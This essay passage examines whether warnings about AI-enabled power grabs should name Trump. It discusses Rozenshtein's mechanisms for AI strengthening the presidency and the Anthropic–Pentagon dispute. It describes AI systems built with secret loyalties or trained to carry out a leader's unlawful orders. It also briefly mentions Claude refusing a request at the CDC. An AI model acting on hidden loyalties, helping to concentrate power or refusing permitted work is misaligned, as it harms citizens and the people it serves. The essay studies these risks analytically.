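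Timing is a respectable reason for this. Five to ten years from April 2025 means 2030 to 2035, after Trump's term ends in January 2029. An analyst who expects the dangerous systems in 2032 has little reason to write about Trump, but would have much more if they expected them in 2028. People who disagree about whether to name him may really disagree about how fast AI will improve.

Forethought's proposed rules apply to whoever holds power. One is that AI in government should not serve partisan interests, and another is that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. People in both parties could accept these rules and still accuse each other of breaking them. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and treated diversity policies as the main source of bias. His supporters could call this a ban on partisan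 AI, while his critics could call it a partisan instruction to AI companies.

### An invented company

The 80,000 Hours overview includes a fictional story, with a note that its author had no real-world actors in mind. In the story, a US company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029, with rivals in China and elsewhere only months behind. The government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council, and Apex takes three of the council's nine seats. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's AI systems predict economic collapse, and he drops the proposal. By 2035 the two companies' executives decide almost everything.

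Even an invented story needs a culprit, and in this one the executives are to blame. The president is one of the few people who try to stop them, so someone who worries most about presidents would learn little about that danger from the story.

80,000 Hours also advises researchers to use less adversarial language, and suggests that "power concentration" will provoke people less than "power grabs". Hadshar, who wrote this overview, also co-wrote Forethought's report. That report names no politicians, but its full title contains both "coups" and "seize power", so leaving out names doesn't keep writing from being alarming. Because the two works share an author, the absence of politicians from both is weaker evidence of a consensus than it might appear.

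The overview warns that efforts to prevent power concentration could backfire by provoking opposition from people who stand to gain from it, giving ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or restraining one actor while helping another. For example, if Congress gives the executive branch more power to inspect AI companies, a company's chief executive will find it harder to build secret loyalties into its AI systems, but government officials may find it easier to misuse those systems.

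Leaving out the actors has a real drawback, because nobody can choose sensibly between remedies without comparing the people they would empower. Inspectors who report to the president are a good remedy if the main danger is a company, but not if it is the president. Forethought partly avoids this problem by giving both the executive and the legislature a role in oversight, but this helps less when the president's party controls Congress and its members are reluctant to question him.

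### Rozenshtein warns about the presidency

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, gave a lecture called *The Unitary Artificial Executive* in October 2025. He argued that AI could greatly strengthen the American presidency without becoming superhuman, and thought existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. He described five mechanisms, each removing a practical limit on presidents.

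| Source of power | What limits presidents now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Most crises end | Constant AI-assisted attacks could justify permanent emergency powers |
| Law enforcement | Officials cannot pursue every offence | Software could find and pursue nearly all of them |
| Public messages | Propaganda takes people, time and money | The government could cheaply tailor messages to every citizen |
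| National security | Congress and the courts can review some operations | Secret systems that nobody can explain could act before anyone reviews them |
| Control of officials | One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees | AI trained on a president's views could check their decisions |

His argument about law enforcement shows how a president could gain power without breaking any law. Congress has often set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would ignore minor offences. If the Department of Homeland Security built a system that found everyone who had overstayed a visa and began a case against each of them, the law would become much harsher than Congress intended. The president could answer that he was faithfully executing the laws, as the constitution requires.

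The most far-reaching mechanism is the one for controlling officials. The White House could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then require civil servants to consult it before making a decision. An official drafting a rule on wetlands permits would learn whether the rule fitted the president's energy policy, even if the president had never thought about wetlands. The president's staff would periodically show him a sample of the model's decisions and correct the model when he disagreed.

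Rozenshtein blames both parties for the growth of presidential power. He says that every administration from Ford to Biden argued for broad executive authority, and that both parties want it when in power. In his cyberattack scenario, the president is a woman who learns that a military AI has already retaliated. But he also calls what is happening in Trump's second term "breathtaking" and nicknames the model trained on a president's views "TrumpGPT".

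Rozenshtein's main real-world example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in early 2025. He said in the lecture that DOGE had used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation, and that it had also used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential. He argued that a system capable of this could also look for signs of disloyalty.

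Rozenshtein was more cautious two months later. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, interviewed him in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* about the lecture. Rozenshtein told him that he was relying on press reports about DOGE's use of the model and did not know how far the work had got. This weakens his best example but leaves the rest of his argument intact. Naming DOGE made his claim possible to check, unlike a statement that "a head of state might use AI to assess his staff".

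Goldsmith also asked whether a model could predict what Trump wants. In September 2025 US forces attacked a suspected drug-smuggling boat and then struck it again. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it if he expected no bad publicity, but conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. A model trained on them might therefore work less well for Trump than for a president with settled views. Considering Trump specifically makes the danger look smaller here, which an analysis of "heads of state" would miss.

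Rozenshtein replied that AI only has to do better than current officials, who also misjudge what the president wants. He thought even a 10 per cent more powerful presidency would matter a great deal. On the day they spoke, the Supreme Court was hearing arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about independent agencies, and he correctly expected it to side with the president.

Many conservatives would welcome the result Rozenshtein fears because voters choose the president but not the officials who obstruct him, which is also why they approve of *Slaughter*. Rozenshtein draws this argument from the Supreme Court's reasoning but rejects it, because he thinks independent officials and slow procedures may be what prevents tyranny. Both views have some force, since officials can frustrate voters by delaying a lawful policy they dislike but can also protect them by refusing to falsify an election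 count. A model that removed all resistance would remove both kinds, but one that was also trained to refuse unlawful orders might keep the more valuable kind, although people would still disagree about what the law required.

### A list of conduct without a president's name

In May 2026 Rozenshtein returned to the subject with two lawyers from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, set out questions for other scholars to study. They described four ways in which AI could weaken checks on the executive:

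- AI systems might carry out orders that a human official would refuse.
- They would not leak to the press.
- They could act before a court had time to intervene.
- They could hide which agency was responsible.

Their examples of scandals that insiders exposed include the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib under Bush and, under Obama, Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents lost track of guns they had let smugglers buy. Citing both lets readers of either party see why whistleblowers matter.

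They then listed twelve recent strains on the constitutional system. The list, which LawAI also published, includes mass firings of inspectors general, pardons for people who commit political violence, prosecutions of political opponents based on doubtful legal theories, and government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They did not name a president, and they wrote that AI would come for the federal workforce "in this administration or a future one".

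Almost every informed reader will think of Trump, but can still judge each item separately. The firings are easy to verify. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, although she did not reinstate them. Other items depend on the reader's view. A Trump supporter might say that "dubious legal theories" describes the New York case against Trump better than anything his own Justice Department has done. Another item is that it has become harder to get a court to block a government policy quickly. Much of this is due to a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, before which single judges had blocked policies nationwide under presidents of both parties.

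O'Keefe and colleagues could have made the list more evenhanded with examples from earlier administrations. The Biden White House, for instance, pressed social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19, which many conservatives regard as censorship. They do add three older trends, including the habitual use of emergency declarations and Congress's tendency to defer to presidents. These show that the problem began before Trump, although a sceptical Republican will probably notice that the recent list is four times as long.

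### Warnings from Trump's supporters

Some people on the right have named the Biden administration when warning about concentrated control of AI. In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen, who had backed Trump, told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings with Biden officials that spring. He said the officials had told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government intended to control the technology through two or three large companies. In their platform that year, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing left-wing ideas on developers.

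Andreessen's account closely resembles Forethought's warning about exclusive access. If a government allowed only a few AI companies and worked closely with them, fewer people would be able to detect abuse. The evidence for his account is limited, since it is largely his recollection of private meetings. He also had money at stake, because his firm invests in start-ups. Still, his account shows that Trump's opponents are not the only people who worry about AI and political power.

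He and Rozenshtein could support some of the same safeguards while naming different presidents as the threat. Both would presumably want more than one company to supply the government with AI, and neither would want a president to decide alone who may use the best systems. A warning that names no president lets them work together, but it also lets each assume that the other side is the real danger. They may therefore stop agreeing the first time someone applies a safeguard to a president one of them supports.

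### Why researchers leave out names

Forethought's best argument for a general warning is that almost anyone could lose from a power grab. Even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards if they choose rules without knowing their own position, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance".

A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose Congress is considering a law to prevent presidents from commanding military robots without a second official's approval. Let *q* be the probability, in one party's estimate, that it will hold the presidency when the law takes effect. Let *L* be the harm it would suffer if a rival president had sole command, and *G* the advantage it would give up by denying sole command to its own president. The party should support the law if

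(1 − *q*)*L* > *qG*, or equivalently *q* < *L*/(*L* + *G*)

If *L* is three times *G*, the party should support the law as long as it thinks its chance of holding the presidency is below 75 per cent. Neither party can be that confident about a law that takes effect after the 2028 election, so both should support it. If the law takes effect tomorrow, Republicans know they will hold the presidency, so *q* is 1. They then have no reason to support it based on the veil of ignorance, though they may still do so on principle or because it would also limit a later Democratic president.

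Naming Trump in a warning makes Republicans think about the law's effect on him, while a warning about "presidents" encourages both parties to think about the next one. This is a strong reason to leave out his name when asking for a permanent safeguard. But the bipartisan appeal of a general warning is weakest when the danger is closest, because delaying the law to win votes would leave the current president unrestrained. Anyone who considers him the main danger would be giving up the protection they most wanted.

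Researchers also want officials to keep talking to them. Much of their advice is technical, such as how to test a model for secret loyalties, and a Republican legislator has little reason to reject it on political grounds. But if the same researcher has publicly called Trump a would-be dictator, the legislator may suspect that the test is also aimed at Trump. In an experiment by Floyd Zhang, Trump supporters who read about Nature's endorsement of Biden became less interested in the journal's article on vaccines, which gives this worry some support. Nobody has shown that criticism without an endorsement has the same effect.

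However, keeping quiet about politicians does not guarantee access. In 2023 many AI safety advocates worked with the Biden administration because it was in power, and they mostly proposed technical measures. Biden included some of these in his executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and many Republicans now associate AI safety with Democrats. Few of the advocates had said anything partisan, but they became linked to one party because Biden took their advice.

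Charity law gives researchers less reason to stay silent than many of them suppose, because it bars charities from opposing candidates but lets them criticise officials. Groups that want to campaign can also set up a separate organisation, as Charlie Kirk did with Turning Point Action alongside his charity, Turning Point USA.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, defines nonpartisanship as not identifying with a political tribe. It recommends this because a cause that gets drawn into a culture war loses potential allies. People can be nonpartisan in this sense without being centrists or avoiding strong positions. A researcher can therefore name Trump as a threat and stay nonpartisan if she would do the same for a Democrat who behaved that way, though Republicans might not believe that she would.

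### The dispute among effective altruists

Many of the people who worry about AI-enabled power grabs belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members mostly keep party politics out of their public work. The economist Robin Hanson gave a popular reason for this when he compared politics to a tug-of-war. Pulling on one side adds little because thousands of others are already pulling each way, but pulling the rope sideways meets hardly any resistance. Paying for malaria nets is an example of pulling sideways, because both parties can support it.

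Some members now argue that this habit does more harm than the movement realises. The US government probably affects AI, foreign aid and pandemic preparedness more than any other institution does, yet members rarely discuss its leaders in public. Researchers leave out conclusions they believe. Organisations that study the political situation keep their findings private, so others cannot correct or build on them. Funders who want to appear neutral avoid the subject, and some research never gets done.

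Silence also misleads people who look to the movement for guidance. Members tend to defer to its senior figures, and if none of them mentions politics, members may conclude that politics does not matter much. Newcomers may conclude the same, or think that the movement has missed something obvious. Like the silent watchdog in the earlier example, an organisation could avoid much of this harm by saying openly that it never comments on politicians, but the missing research would still not get done.

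The evidence on poor forecasting is mixed. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut foreign aid much more than most people in the movement had expected. About two months before the 2024 election, one member had spent an hour or two on the question. He estimated that aid would be about $16 billion higher over a presidential term if Harris won and spent at Biden's level than if Trump won and returned to his first-term level. This brief analysis was better than none because it got the direction right, but it missed the most important event, DOGE's cuts.

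A better forecast might not have saved the programmes either. A few more sympathetic members of Congress probably would not have stopped Musk. But someone might have persuaded him directly, or charities might have made plans to keep the most valuable HIV treatment going. Such preparation is perhaps the best argument for naming a politician, because a charity that expects funding cuts can save money whether or not the politician's supporters agree with its forecast.

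Some advocates of candor have written that individual politicians are probably the most important actors in AI governance, but declined to name any. They want most members of the effective altruism movement to stay nonpartisan, and a few people to analyse politics openly under their own names without claiming to speak for the movement. Others go much further, calling the effort to stop Trump the most important task in the world and arguing that nobody can coherently be an effective altruist and support him. A conservative member who read that might well leave, and the movement would lose someone who could tell it when it was wrong about Republicans.

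Critics of greater political involvement doubt that it would achieve anything, because American elections already attract enormous sums. The movement's main funder was one of the ten largest donors in the 2024 campaign, and Trump still won. Critics also think a more determined effort would have failed and made an enemy of the next president. Supporters of greater involvement reply that a small chance of changing an election can be worth a great deal when so much depends on it. Both arguments are more about campaigning than about whether a researcher should publish an honest analysis of what a president is likely to do.

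One proposal is to have open advocates in both parties instead of staying silent about either. Cryptocurrency companies and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC do this through Democratic and Republican allies who can speak to their own side. A Republican who wanted limits on presidential control of AI would not have to prove he was not a Democrat. But it is hard to find enough such people in a movement that leans to one side, and Republican advocates might have to stay quiet about Trump to remain useful.

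Another proposal is to even out the number of posts from each political side on the movement's online forum. If 80 per cent of members supported one party, each of the others would have to post four times as often to match them. Equal numbers of posts would not make the forum evenhanded, since they do not make the arguments equally good. The proposal would also become unworkable if AI, aid and animal welfare all became partisan issues, because almost every post would need a matching reply.

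### One warning written three ways

The research charity in Washington could express the same concern about AI and the civil service at three levels. It could name a role:

A head of state could make officials clear their decisions with an AI system trained to apply his wishes, which would remove a check on unlawful orders.

It could name an office:

The US president can dismiss the heads of federal agencies that resist him. A president could order every agency to clear its decisions with an AI system trained to apply the president's wishes.

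Or it could name a person, with an invented probability:

> Donald Trump pressed officials to change the 2020 election result and later fired about 17 inspectors general in one night. We think there is a 20 per cent chance that, before January 2029, his administration will require at least one cabinet department to clear its decisions with an AI system trained to apply his wishes.

| Named in the warning | What a reader can check | What a reader can forecast | What a reader can help prevent |
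|---|---|---|---|
| A head of state | Whether such a system could work | Roughly when AI will be able to do this | Developers training AI to follow unlawful orders |
| The US presidency | What the law allows and what agencies have bought | Whether any president will do it by a given date | Misuse by any president, through a law or reports to Congress |
| Donald Trump | His record and current orders | Whether his administration will do it before he leaves | An attempt by this administration, through hearings, lawsuits and officials who know which orders to refuse |

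The warning about a head of state will offend almost nobody and is nearly impossible to refute, because if no leader ever builds such a system, the charity can say that one still could. This makes the warning a poor guide to how worried anyone should be. But it is useful to an AI company writing rules for customers in many countries, because the company can train its models to refuse such help without knowing which leader will seek it.

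The version about the presidency is more useful to Congress. A legislator can ask which agencies use AI to review officials' decisions, who chose the training data and whether employees may overrule it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several remedies for scholars to investigate, including government AI that automatically obeys court orders or reports abuses to Congress. All of these would apply equally to a Democratic president. But the warning gives legislators no reason to act this year rather than in five years.

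Only the warning about Trump supplies that reason, and only that warning could turn out to be badly wrong about a living person. Calling Trump the main threat also implies that he is more likely to do this than others would be in his place, so a figure of 20 per cent means little without a comparison. The charity should also estimate the chance for a typical recent president with the same technology. If that figure were 15 per cent, most of the danger would come from the office itself, and naming Trump would add little except hostility. If it were 2 per cent, leaving him out would hide most of what the staff believed.

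The staff could recommend a law about the presidency, then publish a separate appendix that applies the same tests to Trump, Biden and Obama. A Republican senator could support the law while rejecting the appendix. His opponents would still quote the appendix against him, but he could vote for a bill that did not mention his party's leader.

The version about Trump will also become outdated when he leaves office. The staff will then have to decide whether to publish the same kind of forecast about his successor, and they should commit to doing so before they know the successor's party.

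## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Forethought hoped that both parties would accept rules that named no politician. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already had two such rules for the American military. The military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop these rules. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered the whole federal government to stop using its products.

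### Two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, while Biden was president. The military's terms of use contained both restrictions from the start, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Other terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

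That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whom the administration calls secretary of war, ordered his department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable for them. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

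Both restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Claude could still refuse a request because of its training, as it did in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

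### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that with these two threats Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

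Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to stop using Claude, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the change. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, his declaration would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

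The formal orders Hegseth signed on 3 March were narrower. They relied on two laws and barred Anthropic from military contracts, but did not affect contractors' unrelated business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

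### How each side described the other

In his February statement, Amodei named two uses of AI and one department, but did not mention Trump or Hegseth or accuse the Pentagon of planning to spy on Americans. He wrote about what "the government" could do under current law, and his points would apply equally to a Democratic administration.

Officials replied by attacking the company's motives. Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling", mocked its links to effective altruism and promised the armed forces a "more patriotic" supplier. The General Services Administration, which buys products for federal agencies, said it stood with the president against attempts to politicise national security work. The Biden administration had also accepted the restriction in dispute.

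Michael gave other grounds in his memo, writing that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in November that the problem was the terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This does not match Lin's account, in which Anthropic had held out over only two uses.

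Amodei was blunter in a private message to employees hours after the ban. He said the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". The Information, a technology news site, published the message on 4 March. Amodei apologised for its tone the next day and said it did not reflect his considered views. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal had reported that he urged friends on Facebook to vote for Harris and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord".

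Hegseth signed the designation the day before the leaked message appeared, so the message cannot be the reason for it. Amodei's opinions also do not change what the two rules require. But an official who knew about the Facebook post had some reason to wonder whether Anthropic would interpret the rules more strictly for Trump than for a president Amodei liked.

### The possible abusers in Amodei's essay

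Amodei had written more openly about political power in January, in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He listed the actors most likely to use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He admitted that including AI companies was awkward because he runs one.

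He thought that democracies needed powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, but that they could also use it against their own people. He called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and considered domestic mass surveillance always illegitimate. He found autonomous weapons harder to judge because they have legitimate uses in defence.

The essay thus names a ruling party abroad but only a category at home. Amodei had reasons for singling out China, which already runs a vast surveillance system and is America's closest rival in AI. But an American executive risks far more by naming the president than by naming the Chinese Communist Party, which both American parties distrust. Readers could not tell from the list whether he thought one American politician more dangerous than the rest. He did give a hint on X when he published the essay, writing that its concern for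 democratic rights at home was especially relevant after events in Minnesota, where federal immigration agents had killed two people that month.

By late February he was saying much less about political power when he discussed weapons. In the essay, he had worried that a few people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey. In his statement to the Pentagon, he mostly argued that the technology did not work well enough yet. That argument is easier for a defence secretary to accept, but it no longer applies once the weapons become reliable, which is when the danger described in the essay would be greatest.

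### Who should decide what the military may do

The administration's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws that bind him, and judges can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own limits, the armed forces would have to follow a different policy for each product, and the limits could reflect any kind of politics. For instance, a software company opposed to arming Ukraine could forbid a Democratic president from using its product to plan deliveries. Many people who sided with Anthropic would probably side with the Pentagon in that case.

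Officials also worried that a commander under attack could not wait for a company to approve his software. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the rules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

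Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out, WFMD reported. He said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If so, Anthropic's rule against it would not have restricted the Pentagon or protected Americans any more than the law already did.

Amodei answered that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Most people have been protected by the work it takes to use those records, since an analyst might need days to piece together one person's life. An AI system could do it for the whole country. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company, but government lawyers have argued that this ruling does not cover records anyone can buy.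 People who suspect such surveillance also struggle to challenge it, because courts tend to dismiss their lawsuits unless they can show that the government watched them. In practice, the administration's own lawyers would often decide what "lawful" meant.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill, with votes from both parties, that would have required a warrant for many such purchases. The Biden administration opposed it and the Senate never passed it. The House vote helps Amodei's case by showing that the gap in the law is real and that the concern about it is not left-wing. The bill's failure helps the Pentagon's case, because Anthropic was using a contract to impose a limit that elected officials had considered and not enacted.

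The law on weapons is even less strict. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but not for the government to stop the Department of Health from using Claude or tell private companies whom they may trade with. An elected government can decide how to fight, but that doesn't entitle it to every company's help. Still, Anthropic's refusal protects nobody from surveillance if a rival sells the government the same service, so Americans would need a law to protect them.

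### Two courts and the same facts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different judges. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that the military procurement law behind one designation covers sabotage by an "adversary", and that Anthropic was not an adversary. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years with the restrictions in place, and had recorded no security concerns about it until the dispute became public. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

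Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, add a malicious function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation must be malicious too. The majority disagreed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The two judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever Anthropic intended. Judge Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she thought the law required malice.

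The majority's reading could apply far beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. The timing partly supports this. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public statement and tied it to the contract terms. Earlier still, a senior official told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand", as Scientific American reported. But the press had been reporting on the dispute since January, and Michael's memo listed hostility in the press among the reasons for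 the designation.

A failed negotiation also cannot explain why the ban was so broad. Trump included agencies that have nothing to do with war, and Hegseth's post covered business unrelated to the military. Lin was considering those announcements as well as a designation, while the appeals court was reviewing only the narrower order under the 2018 law. So the refusal may explain the designation, and anger at public criticism may explain much of the rest.

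Which court was right matters to anyone deciding how to word a warning. If officials were punishing speech, Anthropic might have avoided the worst of the punishment by refusing quietly. If they were punishing the refusal itself, leaving out Trump's name did not protect the company, and no other wording would have.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses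 Broad Interpretation*), while Lin's order blocks the wider ban.

### Allies, rivals and politicians

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the deal respected the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic rejected. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Altman said the government should not call Anthropic a supply chain risk, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

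Anthropic's other supporters in court came from across the political spectrum. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and Alan Rozenshtein, who had warned about AI and the presidency the previous autumn. Another brief came from a group that included the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House. The America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon and urged the full court not to rehear the case. Its brief cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

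Politicians split more along party lines, though not completely. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, questioned whether careful analysis or politics had driven Trump's order. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was not seeking re-election, called the Pentagon's handling of the dispute unprofessional and said that a company willing to turn down money deserved a hearing. Two senior Republicans, Roger Wicker and Mitch McConnell, joined two Democrats in privately urging both sides to settle. Some on the right evidently still found Anthropic's rules appealing after Trump called the company radical, but most of them did not need his support.

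### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic had commercial reasons to take a stand. It markets itself as the careful AI company, and the dispute brought it a lot of publicity. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban. Any company also has an interest in keeping an unreliable product out of weapons, where a failure could kill people and ruin the company's reputation.

But the stand was also expensive. Anthropic told Lin that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the ban. Investors do not seem to have stayed worried for long. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, the largest sum from any stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. By then, Lin's order had blocked the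 wider ban for months, so the listing is weak evidence of what that ban would have cost.

In February 2026 the company also gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates in both parties who favour regulating AI, so its involvement in electoral politics was bipartisan but not nonpartisan.

Anthropic and the government kept working together throughout the dispute. Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, and Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined Trump and five other companies in signing a voluntary White House accord on AI. The accord covers internal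 controls and outside auditors.

Lin thought that this kind of cooperation undermined the claim that officials feared sabotage. The cooperation also shows that a critic can keep its access to government if it can supply something the government wants and can't get elsewhere. The research charity in Washington has nothing like Mythos, so officials could stop talking to it without losing anything.

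### Comparisons nobody can make

No leading AI company has publicly called Trump a danger to democracy, so there is no way to tell how much worse Anthropic would have fared if it had. The response to a rule that named no one was already harsh, so naming Trump might not have made it much worse. But he might equally have responded with prosecutions, or refused to let any agency use Mythos.

OpenAI got a contract while claiming to have kept the same limits as Anthropic. It is the closest contrasting case, but the two companies differed in several ways. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, and Altman had praised Trump in public. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political group. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI got the contract.

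Nobody has measured how the dispute affected Republicans' trust in Anthropic, the way Zhang measured the effect on trust in Nature. The two rules also applied under Biden, but his Pentagon is not known to have asked the company to drop them. Anthropic has yet to show that it would refuse a Democratic president who asked, and the Democrats who defended it in 2026 have not had to choose between its rules and a president of their own party.
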